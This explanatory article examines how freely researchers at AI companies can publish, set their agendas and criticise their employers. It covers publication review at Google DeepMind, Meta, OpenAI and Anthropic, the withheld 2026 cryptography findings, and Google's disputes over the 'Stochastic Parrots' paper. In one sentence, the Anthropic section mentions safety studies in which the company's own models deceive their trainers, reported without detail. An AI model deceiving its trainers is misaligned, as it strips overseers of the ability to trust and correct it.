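# How free researchers at AI companies are to publish, choose their work and criticise their employer

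## What is academic freedom, and can a company employee have it?

University scholars claim academic freedom, which means they can choose research questions, publish results and speak in public without being punished by their employer. The idea developed around professors, but much of the research on advanced artificial intelligence now takes place in companies. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta employ scientists who hold the same doctorates as professors and present papers at the same conferences. A company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable models is usually called a frontier lab. Its scientists study systems that their employer sells, and the employer can decide what they investigate, release and say about the company.

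Outsiders can't easily judge how far companies use that power. Most of the evidence comes from leaked documents, resignations and company statements, and it over-represents disputes because people have little reason to leak that a paper was approved without trouble.

### Three freedoms

American universities take their standard definition of academic freedom from the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) agreed with an association of colleges. Under it, teachers have "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", provided they also do their other academic duties. The institution should not censor or discipline them when they speak or write as citizens. But a professor who does research for "pecuniary return" needs an understanding with the university first.

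The main international text is the *Recommendation Concerning the Status of Higher-Education Teaching Personnel* (1997) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science. It includes many of the same rights as the 1940 text, such as doing research without interference and publishing in journals of one's choice. It also explicitly gives academics the right to voice opinions about the institution they work in, which the 1940 text leaves implicit. The AAUP now spells out this right in its *FAQs on Academic Freedom*, where it is called intramural speech.

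Apart from the freedom to teach, which matters little to someone without students, academic freedom consists of the freedom to publish, to set a research agenda (the questions a researcher or team works on, and the direction they expect to take), and to criticise the employer. A person can have one of these without the others. Some company scientists might choose their own topics for years and release none of the results, while others might publish everything they do, but on topics a manager picked.

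Neither text covers company scientists. A footnote to the 1940 Statement extends "teacher" to investigators who do not teach, but only at academic institutions, and the 1997 Recommendation applies only to higher education. UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which member states adopted in November 2017, applies to all researchers, whatever the legal status of their employer. Under it, researchers should help define the aims of their programmes, speak openly about the ethical value of a project, and be able to withdraw on grounds of conscience from work that undermines human welfare. Employers may restrict publication, but the limits should be minimal and set out in the employment contract, with a clear way to appeal.

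UNESCO's text is the best available description of what a company researcher might reasonably ask for, but it offers weak protection. UNESCO only asks governments to "urge" other employers to comply, and the text allows restrictions that are consistent with the employer's own rights. An employer may also depart from the listed rights if it states the exceptions explicitly and narrowly.

### What holds the freedom up in a university

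Three arrangements protect professors' academic freedom more firmly than a promise would. The best known is tenure, a permanent appointment that follows a probation of at most seven years. Under the 1940 Statement, a university must show adequate cause or a genuine financial emergency to dismiss a tenured professor. If the facts are disputed, the professor receives the charges in writing and answers them at a hearing, and both a faculty committee and the governing board should consider the case. A professor dismissed for reasons other than moral turpitude should still receive at least a year's salary. A dean who wanted to dismiss a professor over a paper would therefore have to persuade the professor's colleagues that it showed incompetence or misconduct.

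Those colleagues are the second support. Under UNESCO's 1997 standard, universities should evaluate academics only on academic criteria, as interpreted by their peers. The AAUP's *On the Relationship of Faculty Governance to Academic Freedom* (1994) argues that scholars know their discipline from within, and that when administrators judge competence instead, they sometimes impose penalties on improper grounds. It also argues for the third support, faculty governance, in which professors hold the main authority over teaching, research and academic appointments and have a say in budgets and long-range plans. The AAUP conceded that faculty governance does not guarantee academic freedom, because colleagues can also bully.

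The AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*, written by a committee of professors, held that university teachers are the appointees of the trustees "but not in any proper sense the employees". It compared the relationship to that between federal judges and the president who appoints them. In its view, the trustees hold the university in trust for the public, and scholars answer to the public and to the judgement of their profession.

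Real universities fall well short of this. About three-quarters of American faculty now teach off the tenure track, according to the AAUP, and a university can decline to renew their contracts. The AAUP's standards are recommendations, though roughly three-quarters of the faculty handbooks and union agreements at four-year institutions with tenure draw on them. Funding also limits which topics academics can choose. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (Kirkham, 2022) calls the grant system a form of censorship because senior academics decide which work by junior ones gets funded. A fair comparison for a company scientist includes lecturers on short contracts as well as tenured professors.

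### The terms of company employment

A company scientist has none of the three supports. Under an ordinary contract, the employer owns the results, including code, data and inventions, so the scientist needs its consent to publish them. The employer also assigns the work. A manager may let a good scientist choose projects for years, but can withdraw that freedom at any time. In the United States, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, employment is "at will" by default, so the company can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's London staff, requires a fair reason for dismissal after a qualifying period. Neither system entitles a scientist to a hearing before other scientists.

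Conferences still send company papers to outside peer reviewers, but the company reviews them first, and a researcher's success inside the company can depend on quite different measures. VentureBeat's *How to create space for ethics in AI* (2020) describes interviews in which people who worked on AI ethics inside companies said their employers measured them on productivity and contributions to revenue, with little credit for preventing harm. The value of ethics work is unusually hard to measure in money, so a scientist who improves the company's main model would probably fare better by the same measures.

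The 1915 Declaration of Principles contrasts the university with a business venture and calls institutions that exist to promote their funders' opinions "proprietary". It takes no position on whether such institutions should exist, but says they should not "sail under false colors" by presenting themselves as homes of free inquiry. That standard suits AI companies better than tenure does. A firm meets it if it tells its researchers and the public plainly what it restricts, but not if it recruits on the promise of open science and then withdraws the promise.

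A company employee can have a good deal of academic freedom in practice, and many AI researchers have had it. But the employer grants this freedom and can withdraw it. Whether it lasts depends on what the company gains from it and how much the company wants to keep the researcher.

### Rank and pay

A research career at a large AI company usually begins with an internship during the doctorate, or with a first job as a research scientist or research engineer. Researchers can then rise through grades such as senior, staff and principal, and at some firms the top grade is fellow or chief scientist. Managers have a separate set of grades and allocate staff and computing time. OpenAI and Anthropic give many technical employees the same title, "member of technical staff", so outsiders often cannot tell a person's rank from it.

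No level of seniority at an AI company gives a researcher the protection of tenure. Under American law, the company can normally dismiss its chief scientist as freely as a new recruit, although it loses more by dismissing someone more senior. Here, a senior researcher is a research lead, chief scientist or widely known scientist whom the company would find hard to replace. A junior researcher is early in their career and has neither a team nor a wide reputation.

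Company researchers also face a financial pressure that professors rarely feel. Companies commonly pay them partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments, often over four years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. A researcher with a $2 million equity grant that vests evenly over four years would lose $1.5 million by resigning in protest after one year, and usually the same if dismissed. If the share price had tripled by then, the loss would be $4.5 million. If the shares do not trade on a stock exchange, staff may also need the company's permission to sell those they already own.

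Equity also ties a researcher's wealth to the company's reputation. The 1915 committee wanted scholars to be free of "any pecuniary motive" to express a conclusion that was not their own. One unwelcome paper will seldom change the value of a large company, so equity probably has little effect on any single finding. It is likely to have more effect on a decision to resign or to start a public dispute with the company.

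### Why AI companies were once so open

Some corporate laboratories operated in an academic manner before AI companies existed. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T from 1925, invented the transistor and let Claude Shannon publish the founding paper of information theory in the company's technical journal in 1948. AT&T could allow this because it held a near-monopoly on telephone service, its subscribers' bills paid for the research, and no rival telephone company was in a position to exploit what it published. Even so, Bell Labs kept the transistor secret for about six months after the first demonstration, while its lawyers prepared the patents.

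Microsoft Research, which opened in 1991, followed a similar pattern, funded by the profits of Windows and Office. Its scientists published so much in the ordinary academic way that, Kirkham recalled, it was once described as the "largest computer science department" in the world. Research at both laboratories was not closely tied to the company's products, so a published paper gave away little of what the company was selling that year.

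AI companies took up the custom in the 2010s for the more immediate reason that they needed to hire professors. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, and the few people who understood them well were mostly academics and their students. Google hired Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students in 2013. Facebook (now Meta) hired Yann LeCun the same year to found a laboratory, and he kept his chair at New York University. According to Fast Company, companies attracted these researchers with prestige, computing resources, in-house data and money. But an academic's standing depends on publications, and a scientist who stopped publishing after joining a secretive firm would have lost that standing within a few years, so permission to publish was in effect part of what companies offered.

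AI companies succeeded in recruiting researchers from academia. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, and lists big technology firms' imitation of the academic environment as one sign that industry and academia were converging. Some recruits kept their academic principles. In 2024, while still at Meta, LeCun argued publicly that work does not qualify as science if nobody can read, check and reproduce it.

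When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Within a month, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as powerful AI drew nearer. His email, reproduced by the archive Internal Tech Emails, described sharing everything as the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Elon Musk, another co-founder and a backer at the time, replied "Yup", according to VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*.

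Sutskever said he worried that an unscrupulous group with enough hardware might use published work to build something dangerous. OpenAI soon had commercial reasons to share less, too. By OpenAI's own account, its leaders had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, the company kept its training procedures and the weights of its main models (the numbers that a model learns in training) to itself. The emails show that the founders foresaw this retreat from openness, but not how much of it came from caution and how much from competition, because both were reasons to take the same steps.

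Publication counts suggest that the open period peaked around 2020. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share of AI papers with industry funding rises from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then falls by about a seventh. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. They suggest that companies may have grown reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. But the number of papers at these conferences grew tenfold over the period, so the falling share could partly reflect an increase in papers from outside industry. From 2018 on, company papers documented their methods more fully than academic ones, perhaps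 because companies were by then releasing only work they could safely explain.

### What outsiders depend on

Much of this matters beyond scientists and their employers because universities often cannot do the same research themselves. Companies built all ten of the largest models of 2023, according to a count Houssard cites, and they also hold the computing power and private data behind them. An experiment on how a platform affects its users may need the owner's consent, as Kirkham pointed out, and an academic who depends on that consent has reason to avoid offending the owner. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how poorer universities often depend on free versions of commercial systems, which the owner can restrict, slow down or withdraw at any time.

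Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ease the problem because outsiders can inspect their workings directly. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek have released some, and OpenAI and Google have added open models alongside their closed ones. But these models do not reveal what a company learned while testing its own best system, or how millions of customers use it. The company's researchers may be the only people who know these things. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) also points out that without internal records, an outsider can hardly tell whether a firm releases only its favourable findings.

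After Google's disputes with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team, Ebell, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Towards intellectual freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community*, called for the protection of researchers in that field. Kirkham argued that conferences might penalize companies that do not respect academic freedom by refusing their papers and keeping their staff off program committees. Censorship would then carry a penalty that matters to companies that recruit on their scientific reputation. But the penalty would also hurt the researchers it is meant to help, and exclude findings that no university could produce. The second drawback looks larger now than it did in 2022, since companies have shown that they can announce results through their own channels, without conferences.

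## How does a paper get approved, and what can stop it?

A university scientist can submit a finished paper to a conference as soon as the co-authors agree. At an AI company, the paper must first pass publication review, in which other employees decide whether the authors may release it. Companies seldom describe this process in full, and much of what outsiders know comes from staff who spoke to reporters. The usual steps are fairly clear, but it is harder to find out how strictly each company applies them, and to whom.

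### From draft to release

The author's manager is usually the first to read the work and decides whether it is worth writing up. The author then enters the draft in an internal system, with the intended conference and its deadline, and colleagues who know the subject check the science. Lawyers look for anything the company might want to patent. They need to do this before release because the European Patent Office generally refuses to patent an invention that its owner has already made public (American law allows a year's grace). Product teams check whether the draft reveals how the company's models work, and policy or communications staff may read papers on contentious subjects. A director or vice-president gives final approval. Code, data and model weights normally need separate approval, so a company can release a paper but withhold what others would need to reproduce its results.

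The order varies, and a routine paper may get through in days. Google gave one of the more detailed public accounts in December 2020, during a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, wrote that the company required two weeks for review and that reviewers checked, among other things, whether a draft took account of the latest relevant research. Some of his staff described a looser practice. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never assessed the literature review. Other employees said many drafts reached reviewers a day or less before the conference deadline. If reviewers normally waive rules like these, managers can choose which papers to apply them to.

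Anyone whose approval is required can block a paper, and adding approvers quickly lowers the odds of release. If five people each approve nine papers in ten, and judge independently, only 59% of papers get past all five. Real approvers talk to each other, so the true figure would probably be higher. But approvers have reason to be cautious, because they may be blamed for letting out a valuable secret and gain little from a paper that other scientists admire.

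An author who gets a refusal can revise the paper and try again, or ask a more senior manager to overrule the reviewer. Both routes stay inside the company, and neither is the clear appeal procedure that UNESCO recommended for all researchers. Authors also learn what reviewers dislike and stop proposing it. Even if a company published a count of its refusals, the count would not include papers that were never written for this reason.

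### Four grounds for refusal

Reviewers can stop a paper to protect trade secrets or the company's reputation, to prevent misuse, or because a government has asked. They may refuse a paper for several of these reasons, and the author may not learn which was decisive.

American law protects a trade secret only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, so publication ends the protection for good. An AI company's secrets include the mixture of training data, the design of the network and the many small tricks that make training cheaper. Patents are a poor substitute because a company could hardly tell whether a rival was using its training method. These secrets lose value as rivals discover them independently, so a reviewer who would refuse immediate release may accept a delay. Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, concerned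 that the findings might reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

A paper can hurt the company's reputation, for example by showing that the company's model is less safe than a competitor's. Delaying publication helps less in this case, unless a better model comes out in the meantime. Companies have good reason not to say that they are holding back a paper to protect their reputation. A reviewer can instead ask for more experiments or a fuller literature review, and the author can't easily tell whether the request is sincere. Google introduced a "sensitive topics" review in 2020 for papers on certain subjects, and critics suspected that it was meant to protect the company's reputation.

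Misuse mainly threatens people outside the company. To limit this risk, security researchers customarily report a flaw to whoever can repair it, wait, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for the repair. The custom is of little use when nobody can fix the problem, as with a method of making a pathogen more dangerous.

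Governments have asked scientists to hold back work before. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers submit their papers before publication to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The scheme was voluntary, so a professor who disagreed with the agency could publish anyway. At a company, the request goes to the employer, so the scientist doesn't have that choice.

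### Google DeepMind

The best-documented tightening of publication review happened at Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported it on 1 April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the summary of that report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the new rules included a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals. The embargo applied to work that DeepMind considered "strategic", according to Márquez in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, and the newspaper's sources were talking about generative AI, which produces content such as text and images.

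A six-month embargo is a long delay in AI research. Suppose a team finishes a paper in March. Without an embargo, it could post the paper online at once, submit it in May to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and present it in December. With an embargo from March, the next large conference open to the team would probably be ICLR, which has a deadline in late September and takes place the following spring. A rival might publish the same idea in between and get the credit. By comparison, American universities that take company money for research commonly let the sponsor delay a paper by one to three months, to remove confidential data and file patents.

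DeepMind had seen a competitor benefit from research that Google published. OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Márquez reported that one current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that another source called a ban on publishing a career killer, and that some researchers left because of the rules.

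Some of the reported refusals concern reputation rather than trade secrets. Three former scientists said that DeepMind was reluctant to release studies in which Gemini, Google's main model, looked weaker than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* noted that, according to researchers, the company had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The Financial Times' source for this was a current employee, who said DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act. If both accounts are right, DeepMind's published work may understate the faults of its competitors' models as well as its own.

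A person close to DeepMind disputed the account of the ChatGPT paper, telling the newspaper that the company does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the affected firm a chance to fix the flaws. DeepMind could routinely publish such papers and still have blocked this one. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without seeing the paper or the reviewers' comments.

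DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed. ITdaily traced the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other large AI lab. DeepMind said that it remained committed to research while balancing competitive interests, and that it still shared hundreds of papers a year (TipRanks, *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*). That total is weak evidence about the new rules, because a company could publish that many papers and still withhold the few that would help rivals or embarrass it. To judge the rules, an outsider would need to know how many drafts went into review, what they were about, and what happened to each.

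Under the new rules, DeepMind seems more likely to release work like AlphaFold in part than to withhold it. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and a paper about it would give the makers of rival chatbots little help. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, may therefore have overstated the likely damage when she told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the rules. DeepMind had already made a partial release in May 2024, when the journal Nature published its paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code. The company said it had to balance scientific access against the drug-discovery business of Isomorphic Labs, its sister company. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use that November. The protest worked because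 the paper had been published and everyone could see that the code was missing.

By November 2026, some of DeepMind's London staff were also objecting to legally binding limits on what they may say, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

### Meta

Meta hired Yann LeCun to found its Fundamental AI Research division, FAIR, which published freely for most of its history. In 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that FAIR's work now needed stricter internal review before release. The report had six sources, according to The Decoder, and some employees felt that the change limited their scientific freedom. LeCun considered stepping down that September, partly because Meta had appointed someone else chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory.

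Meta's motive seems to have been much the same as DeepMind's. According to heise online's *FAIR*, Meta wanted the division's scientists to put more effort into products and less into publishing results that other companies could use. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented any researcher from publishing. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, since an extra round of review can delay papers or discourage people from writing them without preventing anyone from publishing.

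There is less evidence about Meta than about DeepMind. Neither heise online nor The Decoder mentions a fixed delay, a list of approvers or a particular paper that Meta stopped. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. His statement was more about releasing models than papers, but it came in the same year as Meta's change to publishing papers, and both changes reduced what outsiders could learn.

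### OpenAI

OpenAI said in its Charter of April 2018, a short statement of principles, that it then published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The passage did not mention competition.

OpenAI first acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given subject. It published the paper but released only a small version of the model, with 124 million parameters. It held back the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students from Brown University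 had built and released a copy of about the same size.

Whether or not the fear was justified, outsiders could follow the decision. OpenAI said it was concerned about misuse, described the kinds of harm it had in mind, and reversed the decision when those harms did not appear. The 2020 GPT-3 paper still gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the sources of its training data.

The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method, giving "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reasons. It included test scores, a long appendix on risks, and the finding that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

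OpenAI gave two reasons for one omission, so readers can't tell whether either would have been enough alone. The distinction matters because the two concerns call for different remedies. OpenAI could address a concern about misuse by showing the details to trusted outsiders, and the report did say that it planned to give some to third parties who could advise on the question. But if the concern was competition, the company had no reason to show them to anybody until they were out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI again gave mixed reasons when it hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users. It cited competitive advantage, user experience and the hope of using the reasoning to monitor the model.

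OpenAI has largely kept to the GPT-4 pattern for its main models. It issues a system card, a document on safety tests and known risks, and says little about training. Its staff still publish separate papers, especially on safety, but these also go through review. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left in October 2024 after six years, wrote that he had helped draft several versions of the company's publication policy. He thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits on publishing, but OpenAI's had become too much for him.

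### Anthropic

Anthropic had a policy of partial secrecy from the start, so it did not have to abandon a tradition of open publication. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company divided its research into work that makes AI systems generally more capable and work that makes them safer or better understood. It said it generally does not publish the first kind because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It publishes a good deal of safety research, including studies in which its own models deceive their trainers.

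This rule is clearer than any the other three companies have offered, but it leaves reviewers a lot of discretion because many findings count as both safety and capabilities work. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, began largely as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful enough to sell. A reviewer at Anthropic could in good faith put a paper on such a method in either category, and that choice would determine whether the public sees it.

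The stated reason also matches the company's commercial interest. A training method that would speed up the whole field would help Anthropic's competitors in particular, so a policy written purely to protect trade secrets would stop many of the same papers. Some of the withholding happens before anyone writes a draft. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in a 2023 interview that Anthropic restricts knowledge of its most valuable efficiency techniques to the employees who need it. Other researchers at the company therefore can't write papers about those techniques.

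### The cryptography results of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic published some findings in cryptography and withheld others, which gives a rare view of what a company considers too open to misuse to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers often test it with some of the rounds removed. Neither attack affected any system in use.

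On 30 November Anthropic announced another result, a theoretical attack on quantum-resistant encryption standards. Outside cryptographers judged it impractical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Five days later the company took a different approach and withheld details. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but did not name the algorithms. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

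The difference fits a misuse test quite well. Anthropic published attacks that had no practical value or that targeted unused schemes or a weakened cipher, and withheld those on systems people rely on. The usual practice of waiting for a repair is hard to apply here, because a software maker can fix a flaw within weeks, while a flaw in the mathematics forces everyone who uses the method to move to another one. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will surely take longer. The statement gives no date for publishing the methods.

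It also names none of the researchers. In an ordinary paper, they would have received credit for what may be the most important result of their careers, and other cryptographers could have checked it. The withheld dates might help an adversary estimate how much work the discovery takes, but they would also show how long the companies and the government knew before the public did.

Both companies said they had consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when", so it is difficult to separate the two grounds for this decision. The companies might have withheld the methods anyway, or they might have published more without the government's involvement.

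Press reports go further and say that the government asked companies to pause research into breaking encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. On 6 December, Reuters cited two anonymous sources who said that all three had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, as relayed in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had reportedly almost stopped in November.

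Two days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The joint statement of 5 December doesn't mention a pause either, and defends such research as good practice. The agency probably did make some kind of request, because several news organisations reported one and it avoided the question. How far each company complied is much less certain.

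A pause restricts researchers more than a refusal to publish does, because it leaves no result to argue over. A company also can't easily treat a request from this government as optional. In mid-2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, and the company disabled both models for everyone, Sherwood News reported. The foreign nationals included some of Anthropic's own employees.

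The NSA has also been considering more permanent arrangements, according to the Reuters report. One proposal would let the agency see any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking first, in effect adding a government reader to the companies' publication review. Another would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them. American clearances normally go only to citizens, so a clearance rule would bar many of the companies' foreign researchers from the work.

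## Are unfavourable findings held back?

Publication review lets a company hold back results it dislikes, but it is hard to show that a company does so routinely. Selective publication means releasing favourable findings more often than unfavourable ones, and it can happen even if every published paper is accurate. A company can also soften the wording of an unfavourable paper before releasing it, or discourage its researchers from starting one.

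The best-known disputes took place at Google and OpenAI, and some of them prove much more than others.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru joined Google in 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In September 2020 she and Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, began writing a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. Mitchell, three other Google researchers and a graduate student joined them. The title, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", compares these models to parrots that repeat language without understanding it.

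*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* surveys earlier work, with 128 references, and reports no experiments. It describes four risks, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Training large models uses so much energy and money that rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change hits poor communities hardest. The training text is too vast for anyone to check for racist and sexist material. Work on ever larger models takes effort away from smaller, carefully chosen datasets. Fluent output also misleads people. In 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested him.

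Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reported that Mitchell had expected readers to find the paper boring. Google's communications department knew about it, and Jeff Dean had told Gebru he would learn from reading it. The paper passed internal review and went to a conference. In late November, the executive Megan Kacholia gave Gebru a week to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names.

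Kacholia sent the objections to Gebru's manager and told the manager to read them to her but not forward them. According to Gebru's notes, the anonymous reviewers thought the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak, and they said Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems it described. They suggested no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. She then offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the work and how, and made future reviews more transparent. If Google refused, she would leave once her team was ready. She also emailed an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of that email. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

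Dean gave staff a different account of the objections in an email, which appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline and that it "ignored too much relevant research", such as newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Bender said she was open to adding references. The draft that MIT Technology Review obtained already cited some work on both subjects and argued that this work had not achieved enough.

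Dean had a fair scientific point about energy. The draft cited an estimate that one elaborate way of developing a language model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reported that he complained at a staff meeting in February 2021 of data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". That April, a largely Google team that included Dean put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, nearly 90 times lower. But Google had not published that number when Gebru's group was writing, and a reviewer could have asked the group to revise the paper, which is how authors normally deal with complaints about citations.

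Google clearly tried to stop an unfavourable paper, and its secrecy left the authors unable to answer their reviewers. According to Simonite, Google said managers feared that Gebru would spread their feedback around the company. It is less clear that she lost her job because of the paper. She had clashed with managers over diversity for two years, and some colleagues suspected a turf battle with teams closer to Google's products.

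The conference's reviewers accepted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and Gebru, 2021), and it was published in March 2021. The acknowledgements credit seven authors but explain that an employer required some of them to remove their names. The listed authors included "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google had no power over Bender, who had tenure at a university. If Google staff had written the paper alone, it would probably have gone unpublished or been leaked. Instead, Google's intervention made the paper famous. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and the conference dropped Google as a sponsor.

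### Mitchell's dismissal

After Gebru left, Mitchell began recording what had happened to her and urging colleagues to apologise, according to a timeline by Bender (2022). Simonite's sources said she wrote a script to collect notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (Axios, 2021) reports that the company accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

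Both accounts could be true, since she may have broken the rules to collect the evidence. Her case is therefore weak evidence of whether Google blocks papers. But in less than three months the company had removed both leaders of the team behind some of its most critical research, and this may have prevented more unfavourable papers than any reviewer did.

Google said in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had revised its research review to make it more consistent and transparent. A source at the company told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Researchers may have found the new rules clearer but no less strict.

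### The "sensitive topics" review

The evidence that Google softened papers is in some ways better than the evidence on the Gebru case, because reporters saw drafts and emails. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) described a policy that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects. Three employees said the policy began in June 2020. It covered dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through this review.

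The clearest example was a paper on recommendation systems such as YouTube's. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", while adding that they needn't hide from the real challenges. The draft raised concerns that the technology could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published paper instead said that such systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed all references to Google products, including YouTube.

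In another paper, according to a single source, the authors toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to.

The best-documented edits were to "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", which showed that a model could reproduce personal information and copyrighted text from its training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's Google authors, called the edits "very much Big Brother stepping in" in a February 2021 email to hundreds of colleagues, which Dastin and Dave saw. He wrote that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had made the authors delete references to Google technology and the finding that the model leaked copyrighted content.

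Google disputed his account. It said it had no objection to the topic, and that its lawyers had edited the paper thoroughly because they found some legal terms used inaccurately. That could explain the removal of a word like "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it does not explain the change from "dangers" to "risks".

The paper still reported its main result, however. In December 2020 four of its authors, none of them then at Google, discussed the deleted Harry Potter passage and copyright question on the blog of an AI laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. As with "Stochastic Parrots", authors outside Google could publish material that their co-authors at the company could not.

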